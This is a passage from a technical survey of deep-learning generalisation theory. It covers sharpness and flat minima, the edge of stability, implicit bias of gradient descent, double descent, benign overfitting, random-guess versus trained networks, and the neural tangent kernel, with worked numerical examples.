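| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The two positive results in the middle column need assumptions about the training set. For the network without biases, for example, the number of examples has to be at least of order d log d. In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test accuracy declined further late in training. With layer normalisation, SAM found a solution that generalises, but low sharpness can't explain this because equally flat memorising solutions exist.

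Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, argue for a positive result with different data. Their inputs are Gaussian vectors with d coordinates, their labels depend on only a few directions, and the training set has n = d examples. For ReLU networks that fit the data with hidden units pointing in the wrong directions, they find that the trace is at least about √n times the smallest possible, however one rescales the network. They then state that if the labels have little noise and the network can closely approximate the true function, every exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a test loss that shrinks as n grows.

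They attribute the conflict with Wen and colleagues to the data, arguing that Gaussian inputs are unlikely all to be corners of their convex hull. But d Gaussian points in d dimensions are all corners with probability one. These points are also linearly independent, so a ReLU unit can be active on one and inactive on the rest, even without a bias. A memorising network can therefore reach the same minimum trace. For plain ReLU units, the result seems to need more than d examples or a further restriction on the weights.

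### Removing the symmetry altogether

In the two-weight example, only the product p = wa affects the output. As a function of p, the loss is (p − 1)²/2, and its curvature is 1 whichever weights produce p. Miyagawa's *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) generalises this by treating all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measuring the trace of the Hessian on the resulting space. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar approach, on the grounds that some of the loss surface's flat directions come from how the weights represent a function and not from the function itself.

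Miyagawa connects this corrected flatness to the function through the first layer, which multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. A small change in the input therefore has the same effect as some small change in W₁. If small changes to the weights barely alter the outputs on the training inputs, small changes to those inputs barely alter the outputs either. Low test error follows if almost every new input also lies near a training input, which is a demanding condition because covering a space with many dimensions takes an enormous number of points. The result also requires an exact fit and assumes that gradients on the reduced space can be compared with those of W₁.

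Even after the symmetry is removed, curvature depends on how distance is measured. For example, describing the same function by q = p³ instead of p, and measuring distance in q, changes the curvature at the solution from 1 to 1/9. Miyagawa therefore fixes a metric, a rule for measuring distances on the reduced space, before defining flatness. A theory that uses the resulting flatness to compare networks has to justify its choice of metric.

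Another response keeps the ordinary weights but combines sharpness with their norm. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) does this with a PAC-Bayes bound and notes that a rescaling that lowers one quantity often raises the other. The two-weight example is an exception because its sharpness and squared norm both equal w² + a² at an exact fit.

### The step-size limit

So far the sharpness has been a property of the end point of training. It also determines whether gradient descent can stay there. Near a minimum θ\*, the gradient is approximately the Hessian times the displacement θ − θ\*. Along a direction in which the Hessian has eigenvalue λ, one step with learning rate η therefore gives

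new displacement = (1 − ηλ) × old displacement

The displacement shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started. A minimum is therefore stable for gradient descent only if its sharpness is at most 2/η.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At (1, 1) the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so a small error shrinks at each step. At (10, 0.1) the factor is about −9, so a small error changes sign and grows ninefold at each step. Gradient descent with this learning rate can settle at the first point but not the second, even though both represent the same function.

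In stochastic gradient descent, the limit on curvature also depends on the batch size. Miyagawa shows that if the average squared displacement does not grow from one step to the next, the corrected trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. At a given learning rate, smaller batches therefore have a lower limit on curvature, which is consistent with the flatter solutions that Keskar and colleagues found with small batches. The bound does not by itself show that large batches must end up near their higher limit.

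### The edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that training routinely reaches this limit. They trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, without the noise of small batches, and tracked the sharpness. It rose steadily early in training, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then hovered there, while the loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues count it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

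The linear calculation predicts that training should blow up once the sharpness passes the limit. Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained why it does not by including the next term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the sharpness itself changes as the weights move. They called the mechanism self-stabilisation, and the two-weight example shows it clearly. Write r = wa − 1 for the error in the output and S = w² + a². With η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent changes S by exactly

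−0.4r − 0.4r² + 0.01Sr²

When S is near 20, each step changes S by about −0.4r − 0.2r². Above the limit, the error r changes sign at every step. The first term therefore roughly cancels over two steps, but the second always lowers S.

Gradient descent starts at w = 4.6 and a = 0.2274, where S is 21.2 and the output is 0.046 too high. The error grows by about 12% per step. After about 30 steps the output is swinging by almost 0.9 on either side of the correct value, and these swings have brought S down to about 20. They then die away, and gradient descent settles at weights of roughly 4.32 and 0.23, where S is about 18.7. In a real network, the gradient often keeps pushing the sharpness back up, so it hovers near the limit instead of settling below it.

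Central flows, which Cohen, Damian and colleagues presented in 2025, describe the average path and leave out the individual swings. With a single unstable direction, the flow is

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − ½σ² ∇S(θ)

where S(θ) is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The size of σ² is not a free setting, because only one value keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. In their experiments, this flow closely followed the time-averaged path of gradient descent on real networks, and they derived similar flows for optimisers that adapt their step sizes.

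### From stability to test error

These results explain a good deal about optimisation, including the sharpness at which training ends and why training still makes progress at step sizes that the linear calculation rules out. But the derivations of the stability limit and the central flow use no information about new data, and they are the same for random labels as for true ones. When S falls from 21.2 to 18.7 in the two-weight example, gradient descent ends at the same function it started next to, so the lower sharpness does not improve the test error at the end of training.

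A large step can affect test error only if it excludes some functions altogether. If the label in the example is y instead of 1, an exact fit has wa = y and a sharpness of at least 2y. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle on an exact fit for any label above 10, because even the flattest version of the required function is too sharp.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, turned this effect into a generalisation theorem. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single number as input. Such a network draws a line with kinks in it. Under the squared error, they proved that at any point where the loss is twice differentiable and the sharpness is at most 2/η,

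∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + x_max √(2L)

where x_max, taken to be at least 1, limits the size of the inputs. The integral adds up the changes of slope at the kinks, each multiplied by a weight g(x) that is largest in the middle of the data and falls to zero at the ends. With η = 0.1 and a loss near zero, the weighted total can be at most about 9.5. The number of hidden units does not appear.

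The proof splits the Hessian into two parts. The first is the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training examples, and its largest eigenvalue is at least 1 plus twice the integral. A kink in the middle of the data adds to this eigenvalue because many examples activate the unit responsible. The second part depends on the network's remaining errors, and its effect is at most 2x_max√(2L). The bound follows because no eigenvalue of the whole Hessian can exceed 2/η.

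The theorem limits memorisation. If the true function is zero and the labels at n evenly spaced inputs are pure noise, an exact fit has to zigzag between neighbours about 1/n apart, so its slopes are of order n. With about n kinks, the total change of slope is of order n². Gradient descent therefore can't settle on an exact fit unless the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², however many hidden units the network has.

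Qiao and colleagues then bounded the generalisation gap. On an interval away from the ends of the data, where g stays above a fixed constant, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. If the network also fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, and its weights stay bounded, its mean squared distance from a sufficiently regular true function shrinks as n^(−4/5). This is close to the best rate any method can achieve. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a solution, although it did in their experiments. A larger step is not always better, because past some size the limit excludes the true function as well.

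The proof of the gap bound is classical. The inequality defines a class of functions, and uniform convergence over that class follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over a finite approximation to it. Local analysis of the minimum makes the class small enough for this method to work.

### More than one input

The argument gives much weaker guarantees when inputs have many coordinates, as real inputs do. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) showed that large steps still favour smooth functions for such inputs. It also gave a function that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well at any fixed step size, although a stable network with two hidden layers can represent it.

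In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025), Liang, Qiao and colleagues extended the generalisation theorem to inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions. They bound the largest generalisation gap among stable solutions with bounded outputs by a multiple of n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. (Kharel and colleagues, discussed below, quote the slightly slower rate n^(−1/(2d+4)).) They also proved that no method of estimating the test error from the training data can guarantee, across all stable solutions, an error that shrinks faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). In ten dimensions, halving this lower limit takes about 45 times as much data. For solutions with small weights, which weight decay favours, the known upper bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data halves it.

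The weakness is at the edge of the ball, where the weight g almost vanishes. For a unit that switches on at a distance t from the centre, g behaves like (1 − t)^(d+2). In ten dimensions, a kink halfway to the edge counts only 1/4,096 as much as one at the centre. A high-dimensional ball also has room for a huge number of separate caps near its surface. A network can place a different unit in each cap, each with large weights and activated by very few training points, and remain flat. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

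This happened in their experiments, where they trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples with ten inputs each. The true function was linear and the label noise had a variance of 1. With a learning rate of 0.9, the sharpness hovered around 2/η, about 2.2, as the edge of stability predicts, but the network still overfitted. Each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data. The network's mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance, compared with 0.055 for a network trained with a small learning rate and weight decay.

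Data from a uniform ball may be an unusually hard case, since photographs and text have far more structure. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) argues that generalisation depends on how easily ReLU units can split the data into small isolated groups. This is harder when the data lie close to a low-dimensional structure, and gradient descent then tends towards features that many examples share. That analysis, too, covers only networks with one hidden layer.

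In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) conclude from the examples on both sides that flatness alone cannot characterise generalisation. Their bounds also depend on the architecture, the data and how long training stays near a minimum.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, use curvature without requiring flatness. They add a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights and compute an effective dimension from the Hessian and the output gradients at the trained solution. For a model that is linear in its parameters, it equals

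Σⱼ (μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ))²

where the μⱼ are the curvatures of the unpenalised loss. A direction much steeper than λ counts as about one dimension, however steep it is, and a direction much flatter than λ counts as almost none. A minimum with ten very steep directions therefore has an effective dimension of about ten, although its sharpness may be enormous. The expected gap is then at most of order √(effective dimension / n), provided that the trained predictions vary regularly with the labels. The theorem applies to deep networks as well as shallow ones, but the gap it bounds is for fresh noisy labels on the training inputs, not for new inputs.

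## Which solution training selects, 2017 to 2026

When a network has more parameters than it needs, many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly, and some of them are useless on new data. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced useless ones by fitting 11 training examples while training the network to fail on five test examples. They also point out that a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, can classify its training images perfectly and get 10,000 test images wrong. Ordinary training hardly ever ends at such a solution, so theorists began to study which exact fit a training method returns. They call a method's tendency to reach some exact fits rather than others its implicit bias.

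### The shortest exact fit

The simplest case is linear regression with more weights than examples. Take n inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Its gradient is

Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, then w stays a weighted sum of the training inputs at every step. With a small enough learning rate, it converges to an exact fit ŵ of that form (provided the inputs are linearly independent). Any other exact fit is ŵ + v, where v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input. So v is perpendicular to ŵ as well, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

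‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖²

Gradient descent therefore returns the exact fit with the smallest norm, even though the loss contains no penalty on the norm.

Suppose a linear model has one training example, with input (2, 1) and label 5. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits it. Gradient descent from zero moves along the direction (2, 1) and stops at w = (2, 1), whose length is 2.24. A method that uses only the sign of the gradient, and so moves every weight by the same amount, stops at (5/3, 5/3), whose length is 2.36. For a new input (0, 1), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 5/3. Which method predicts better depends on the true weights. Gradient descent is exactly right if they are (2, 1), but does worse than the other method if they are (0, 5).

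### Margins without a margin penalty

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing forever. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which is the one a support vector machine computes.

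An example with score m contributes about e^(−m) to the loss. Suppose the weight vector has length 10, and two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. Their scores are 10 and 20, so they contribute about e^(−10) and e^(−20), and the closer example has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step. As the weights grow, only the examples closest to the boundary still affect the direction of the weight vector.

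Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the distance from the limiting direction shrinks only as 1/ln t, so halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. This is one reason test error can keep falling long after training error has reached zero.

In 2019, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by cᴸ for some fixed L. ReLU networks with L layers and no biases have this property. Dividing the smallest score on the training set by ‖θ‖ᴸ gives a normalised margin that doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. Lyu and Li proved that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases, and the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising the margin.

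This theorem partly supplies a proof that gradient methods find large margins, which Bartlett and colleagues lacked in 2017. But in a nonlinear network, a point can satisfy the first-order conditions without having the largest margin, even among nearby points. The theorem also holds for random labels, where training increases the margin, but only to a small value. To explain low test error, a theory must also include a property of the data that makes a large margin possible.

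### Low rank in matrix factorisation

Linear networks with several layers can represent only linear functions, but gradient descent can find a different solution with them than with a single layer. Researchers study this with matrix sensing, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries, with known weights. The estimate is a product W₂W₁, and gradient descent trains both factors from small random values.

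A single singular value σ of the product shows what happens. If the factors contribute equally and the target value is s, then under gradient descent with tiny steps

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ on the right-hand side makes growth slow near zero, and a larger target makes it faster. If two directions have targets of 1 and 0.5, and each starts at a millionth of its target, the stronger one reaches half its target at time 6.9, when the weaker one has grown only to 0.0005. Training therefore adds directions roughly one at a time, strongest first, and a matrix with few strong directions can fit the measurements before the rest have grown.

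Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that this procedure minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen gave a counterexample in 2020, using a 2 × 2 matrix with off-diagonal entries of 1, a bottom-right entry of 0 and an unknown top-left entry x. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much closer to rank one. Razin and Cohen proved that from some starting points x goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, so training moves the matrix towards rank one while every norm grows without limit.

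A low-rank bias helps when the true matrix has low rank. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) restate a guarantee for two linear layers. If the measurements roughly preserve the lengths of low-rank matrices and the starting weights are small enough, gradient descent recovers the true matrix to within a small error, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. They say this is the only result available to them that covers gradient descent with ordinary step sizes and starting weights that do not depend on the data.

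### Double descent

The smallest-norm solution also explains a curve that Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and colleagues described in 2018. Textbooks show test error falling as a model grows and then rising as it starts to overfit. Belkin and colleagues kept enlarging the model past the size at which it first fits the training data exactly, and test error fell again. They called this double descent. In networks with one hidden layer and ten outputs, trained on 4,000 MNIST digits, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, one for each number the network had to fit.

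Linear regression shows the same peak. Suppose there are 100 training examples with p independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². Below the threshold, with ordinary least squares, the noise adds σ²p/(99 − p) to the test error on average when p is below 99. Above it, with the smallest-norm exact fit, the noise adds 100σ²/(p − 101) on average when p is above 101.

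| Number of features | Test error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11σ² |
| 50 | 1.0σ² |
| 90 | 10σ² |
| 110 | 11σ² |
| 200 | 1.0σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² |

With about 100 features, there is only one way to fit 100 labels, and it usually requires huge weights. With 1,000 features there are many ways, and the smallest-norm solution spreads the fit over all the features. This also spreads the signal, so when all 1,000 features are equally strong, the solution captures on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true weight vector.

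Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern networks in 2019. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels changed at random. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where the network could just fit the training set, and then fell again. The standard ResNet18, with 64 channels in its first layer, was well beyond the peak. In a sufficiently large network, test error could follow the same pattern during a single long training run. More data moves the peak towards larger models, so it can make a model of fixed size worse. In some of their translation experiments, quadrupling the number of training sentences raised the test loss.

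To cover all these cases, they defined a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. Test error peaks where this number is close to the size of the training set. Unlike VC dimension, effective complexity depends on the data and the length of training as well as on the architecture. It locates the peak but does not give the test error on either side. The peak was most pronounced with noisy labels, and stopping training early often removed it.

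### When fitting noise does no harm

In the table, 1,000 equal features make the noise harmless but lose most of the signal. *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020), by Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler, gives conditions under which an exact fit can keep the signal and still make the noise harmless. The inputs need a few strong directions, which carry the signal, and very many weak ones.

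Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the input along its principal directions. Leaving out the k strongest, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the rest:

rₖ = (Σ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where every sum runs over i > k. If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. If one of them dominates, both are close to 1. Now take the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant greater than 1. For the smallest-norm exact fit, the excess test error caused by label noise is then, up to constant factors,

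σ² (k/n + n/Rₖ)

They proved a lower bound of the same form, so the two effective ranks determine how harmful the noise is. A separate term covers the error in learning the signal.

With 100 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equal weak ones, k is 10 and both ranks are 100,000. The formula gives 10/100 + 100/100,000, or about 0.1 times the noise variance. Almost all of this is the usual error from estimating ten weights from 100 noisy examples.

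The weak directions add so little error for the same reason that memorised noise did little harm in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. If each direction has a variance of 1/100,000, the weak parts of two different inputs have an inner product of only about 0.003, positive or negative, compared with about 1 for the weak part of an input with itself. The errors stored from the 100 noisy labels therefore mostly cancel at a new input, and their sum has a variance of only about 0.001σ².

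Now suppose there are only 100 weak directions, each with a variance of 1/100. The effective rank r₁₀ is 100, which is less than bn, and no other k gives a larger one, so the guarantee no longer applies. Different inputs have inner products of about 0.1, and the 100 stored errors add up to an error about as large as the noise. With 110 directions for 100 examples, the model is also close to the peak of the double descent curve.

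### From linear models to networks

These results are exact because a linear model's parameters multiply fixed features, which gives the smallest-norm solution an explicit formula. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so theorists can calculate how noise in each label affects each prediction. Kernel methods allow the same calculation because they are linear models in a different and often infinite set of features. Simon and colleagues list kernel regression and deep linear networks among the settings where learning has a full mathematical solution.

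A network changes its features during training, so it has no fixed list of variances λᵢ from which to compute an effective rank. The formulas carry over to very wide networks that stay close to their tangent kernel, but for other networks they are at best an analogy. Experiments also suggest that fitting noise is usually less benign in practice. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that networks trained on noisy labels typically show tempered overfitting, in which the noise does limited but lasting damage.

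### Gradient descent without the noise

Researchers have also removed parts of ordinary training to test which ones matter. One such part is the randomness of small batches, which Keskar and colleagues had credited with steering training away from sharp minima. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues removed this randomness by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. This lowered accuracy, and they then tried to recover the loss.

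| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| … and a limit on gradient length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| … and a gradient penalty, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| … and the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty comes from earlier theory. To a good approximation, small-batch training with learning rate η behaves like smooth descent on the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, using fixed blocks of images. Adding it to small-batch training raised accuracy only to 95.81%, as expected if small batches already had that effect.

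These runs still used random image cropping and flipping. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues created ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on the fixed collection. Full-batch training reached 95.11% and small-batch training 95.20%, so random batches are not necessary for good generalisation on this task. Implicit bias may still matter, because the method was still gradient descent and an explicit penalty replaced the bias of small batches.

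### Guessing the weights

Chiang and colleagues' "guess and check" method uses no gradients. It draws every weight at random, tests the network on the training set, and repeats until it finds a network that makes no errors. If such networks generalise as well as trained ones, then good solutions must take up most of the space of exact fits, and any method that finds a fit will probably find a good one. Chiang and colleagues call this the volume hypothesis.

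Guessing takes a very large number of tries, since a random labelling matches 32 two-class examples only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They guessed the weights of a LeNet with more than 10,000 parameters by drawing them uniformly between −1 and 1. Among networks with similar normalised training loss, the guessed ones had about the same test accuracy as those trained by stochastic gradient descent. Most guessed networks had a higher loss, so without matching on loss the trained networks would have done much better. Two other gradient-free methods also generalised about as well on larger training sets, but they search step by step, so their results are weaker evidence about volume.

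One reason random weights could generalise is that far more settings of the weights compute some functions than others. In the two-weight network a·max(wx, 0) with positive inputs, the output is zero whenever w is negative, whatever the value of a. If w is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all settings therefore compute the zero function, while the settings that compute any other function form only a curve.

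Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured this bias in 2018 in a network with seven binary inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 10³⁸, ways to label them all. In ten billion random draws of the weights, some labellings appeared very often, although even one repeat would be very unlikely if all labellings were equally probable. The frequent labellings were mostly simple, meaning that a standard compression algorithm could greatly shorten their list of outputs.

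Chris Mingard and colleagues then asked in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021) whether training chooses functions with the same probabilities as random sampling. They trained networks many thousands of times on the same data, for instance 10,000 two-class MNIST images, and recorded each network's predictions on 100 test images. They compared the frequency of each set of predictions with its probability under random weights that fit the training data. They could not sample such weights directly, so they estimated these probabilities with a Gaussian process. The frequencies and estimates agreed closely across many orders of magnitude. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process approximation assumes infinite width and does not apply to practical networks.

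*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), by Mingard and others, returns to the 2¹²⁸ labellings. The number of labellings grows exponentially with their complexity, so a learner that chose uniformly at random among those that fit the training data would almost always pick a complex one and do no better than chance on new inputs. In an ordinary network, the probability of each labelling falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, which offsets this growth. When Mingard and others weakened this bias by increasing the variance of the random weights, the networks generalised worse on simple targets. This is good evidence that the bias matters, at least in a toy setting. The result depends on the target being simple, and complexity is easier to measure in this setting than for functions on photographs.

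### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein repeated the guessing experiments and found a problem with how Chiang and colleagues had run gradient descent. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 give LeNet very large outputs, so as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero, the gradients almost vanish and training effectively stops. Guessing is unaffected because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases does not change its classifications.

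Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks for each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. Guessing reached an average test accuracy of 82.8%, well above the 50% expected from chance, so the architecture has a useful bias of its own. Gradient descent reached 83.6% when it started from weights between −1 and 1. With a standard starting scale it reached 96.3%, making less than a quarter as many errors as guessing. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data, it improved nearly all of them.

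Peleg and Hein then changed the width and the depth separately, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. Wider networks did better after gradient descent, but width made little difference to how well guessed networks did or to the chance that a guess would fit the training set. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent, which found larger margins in wider networks. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing also improves with width. Peleg and Hein trace this to the way Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss, which makes networks of different widths hard to compare.

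Depth had the opposite effect. As depth increased, guessed networks generalised worse and trained networks either did worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts in general, and experiments with at most 32 training images cannot show what happens on datasets where deep networks normally do well.

### What a typical exact fit does

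Alexander and colleagues moved the comparison between guessing and gradient descent to matrix sensing, where they could prove results. As the width grows, the entries of a product of random matrices behave increasingly like independent Gaussian numbers. The measured part of the matrix then gives no information about the rest, so guessing until a matrix fits the measurements is no better than drawing a single matrix and ignoring the data. The proof covers linear layers and symmetric nonlinearities such as tanh, but not ReLU. Since gradient descent provably succeeds with two linear layers, this was the first proved case in which guessing does worse than gradient descent.

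Depth helps guessing in their setting. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, nearly every guess that fits is close to it. They confirmed both effects on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements. The result for depth does not contradict Peleg and Hein's results on images, because it requires linear layers and a true matrix of rank one, the kind that deep products tend to produce. The result for width keeps the permitted training error fixed as the network grows, and Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter limit might change the outcome.

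Madhow and Wang proved a positive result for ReLU networks. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true labels, and that the learner picks at random from all networks of width W and depth D that fit the n training examples. Let p be the share of all weight settings that fit the data. The proof is roughly as follows. A network with test error t fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so the learner picks a network with at least that error with probability at most about e^(−tn)/p. This bound is small once t is slightly above ln(1/p)/n.

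The remaining task is to show that p is not too small. Madhow and Wang place a copy of the small network inside the large one and use negative biases to keep the other units switched off. The weights leading out of those units can then take any value, because the units output zero. Only about wWD weights have to stay within narrow ranges, out of roughly W²D. With logarithms and other factors left out, the test error is at most of order

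wdWD / n

For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, far smaller than the large network's parameter count of about ten million. But the bound still requires hundreds of thousands of examples, and it gets worse as the network gets wider. It shows that extra width does limited harm, but doesn't explain why width helps. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound has a floor of order Wε, which is above 1 for this network when 1% of the labels are wrong.

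When data are scarce, a typical exact fit can be much worse than the one training finds. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied linear classifiers with far more dimensions than examples. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, and the distance between the clouds stays fixed as the dimension grows. They proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the data have nearly the same test error.

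For 150 examples in 3,000 dimensions, with the two centres two standard deviations apart, their equations put this typical error at about 48%, compared with 16% for the best possible classifier. The first gradient step from zero points in the direction of the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. That direction almost always fits all 150 examples too, and its test error is about 41%. In Chen and El Alaoui's simulations, gradient descent run to convergence beat the typical exact fit at every ratio of examples to dimensions they tried. Good solutions exist, but they are so rare that random sampling would almost never find one.

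Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney had analysed the same model in 2021 and concluded that good classifiers are abundant. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption that holds only if the distance between the two clouds grows with the dimension. With a signal this strong, most exact fits are good and the choice of optimiser matters little.

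## Linearised networks and the learning of features, 2018 to 2026

The exact results for linear regression also apply to a neural network whose weights barely move during training. For weights θ close enough to their starting values θ₀, the network's output f is approximately equal to its first-order Taylor expansion:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side can depend on the input x in a complicated way, but it is linear in θ. Training this linearised network is therefore a linear regression, with one fixed feature for every weight.

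### The tangent kernel

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. A gradient step then changes the weights by −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). Putting this into the expansion gives the change in the output at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set:

change in f(x) = −η Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x′. In the two-weight network a·max(wx, 0), the gradient with respect to (a, w) is (wx, ax) when w and x are positive, so K(x, x′) = (w² + a²)xx′ for positive inputs. With w = a = 1, a learning rate η = 0.1 and a single training example with input 1 and label 1.5, the output at 1 is too low by 0.5. One gradient step raises the output at 1 by about 0.1 and the output at 2 by about 0.2. The step also moves both weights to 1.05, which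 increases K(1, 1) from 2 to 2.205, so the next step uses a slightly different kernel.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this change in the kernel vanishes as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. A network with one hidden layer of m units shows why. Let its output be

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ max(wᵣ·x, 0)

where each aᵣ is fixed at +1 or −1. With 10,000 units the factor in front is 0.01. If one unit's weights move by 0.01, the output at an input of length one changes by at most 0.0001, but 10,000 such changes can add up to 1. So the output can change a lot while every unit stays almost where it started. The kernel is an average over the units. It comes out nearly the same for any random starting weights, and it hardly changes when each unit moves so little.

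Jacot and colleagues proved this for networks of any depth with smooth units. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the variance of the starting weights. Training then amounts to kernel regression. If the network starts with an output of zero, it ends at the exact fit whose weights are closest to the starting weights. During training, the error along an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λt), so the network first fits the components with large eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues suggested this as a reason why stopping early reduces overfitting.

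Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a deep network of finite width, if it is wide enough, follows its limiting kernel closely enough to learn at the best possible rate in the number of examples n. For a target that the kernel can represent, and with no special assumption about the kernel's eigenvalues, their theorem requires a width of order n^2.5. With 50,000 examples, that is more than 500 billion units per layer, ignoring constant factors.

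### A bound computed before training

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used the kernel to bound the test error of a very wide network with one hidden layer. For inputs of length one, the kernel matrix H has entries

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − angle between xᵢ and xⱼ) / 2π

If y is the list of training labels, then with high probability, and apart from a smaller term,

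test error ≤ √(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n)

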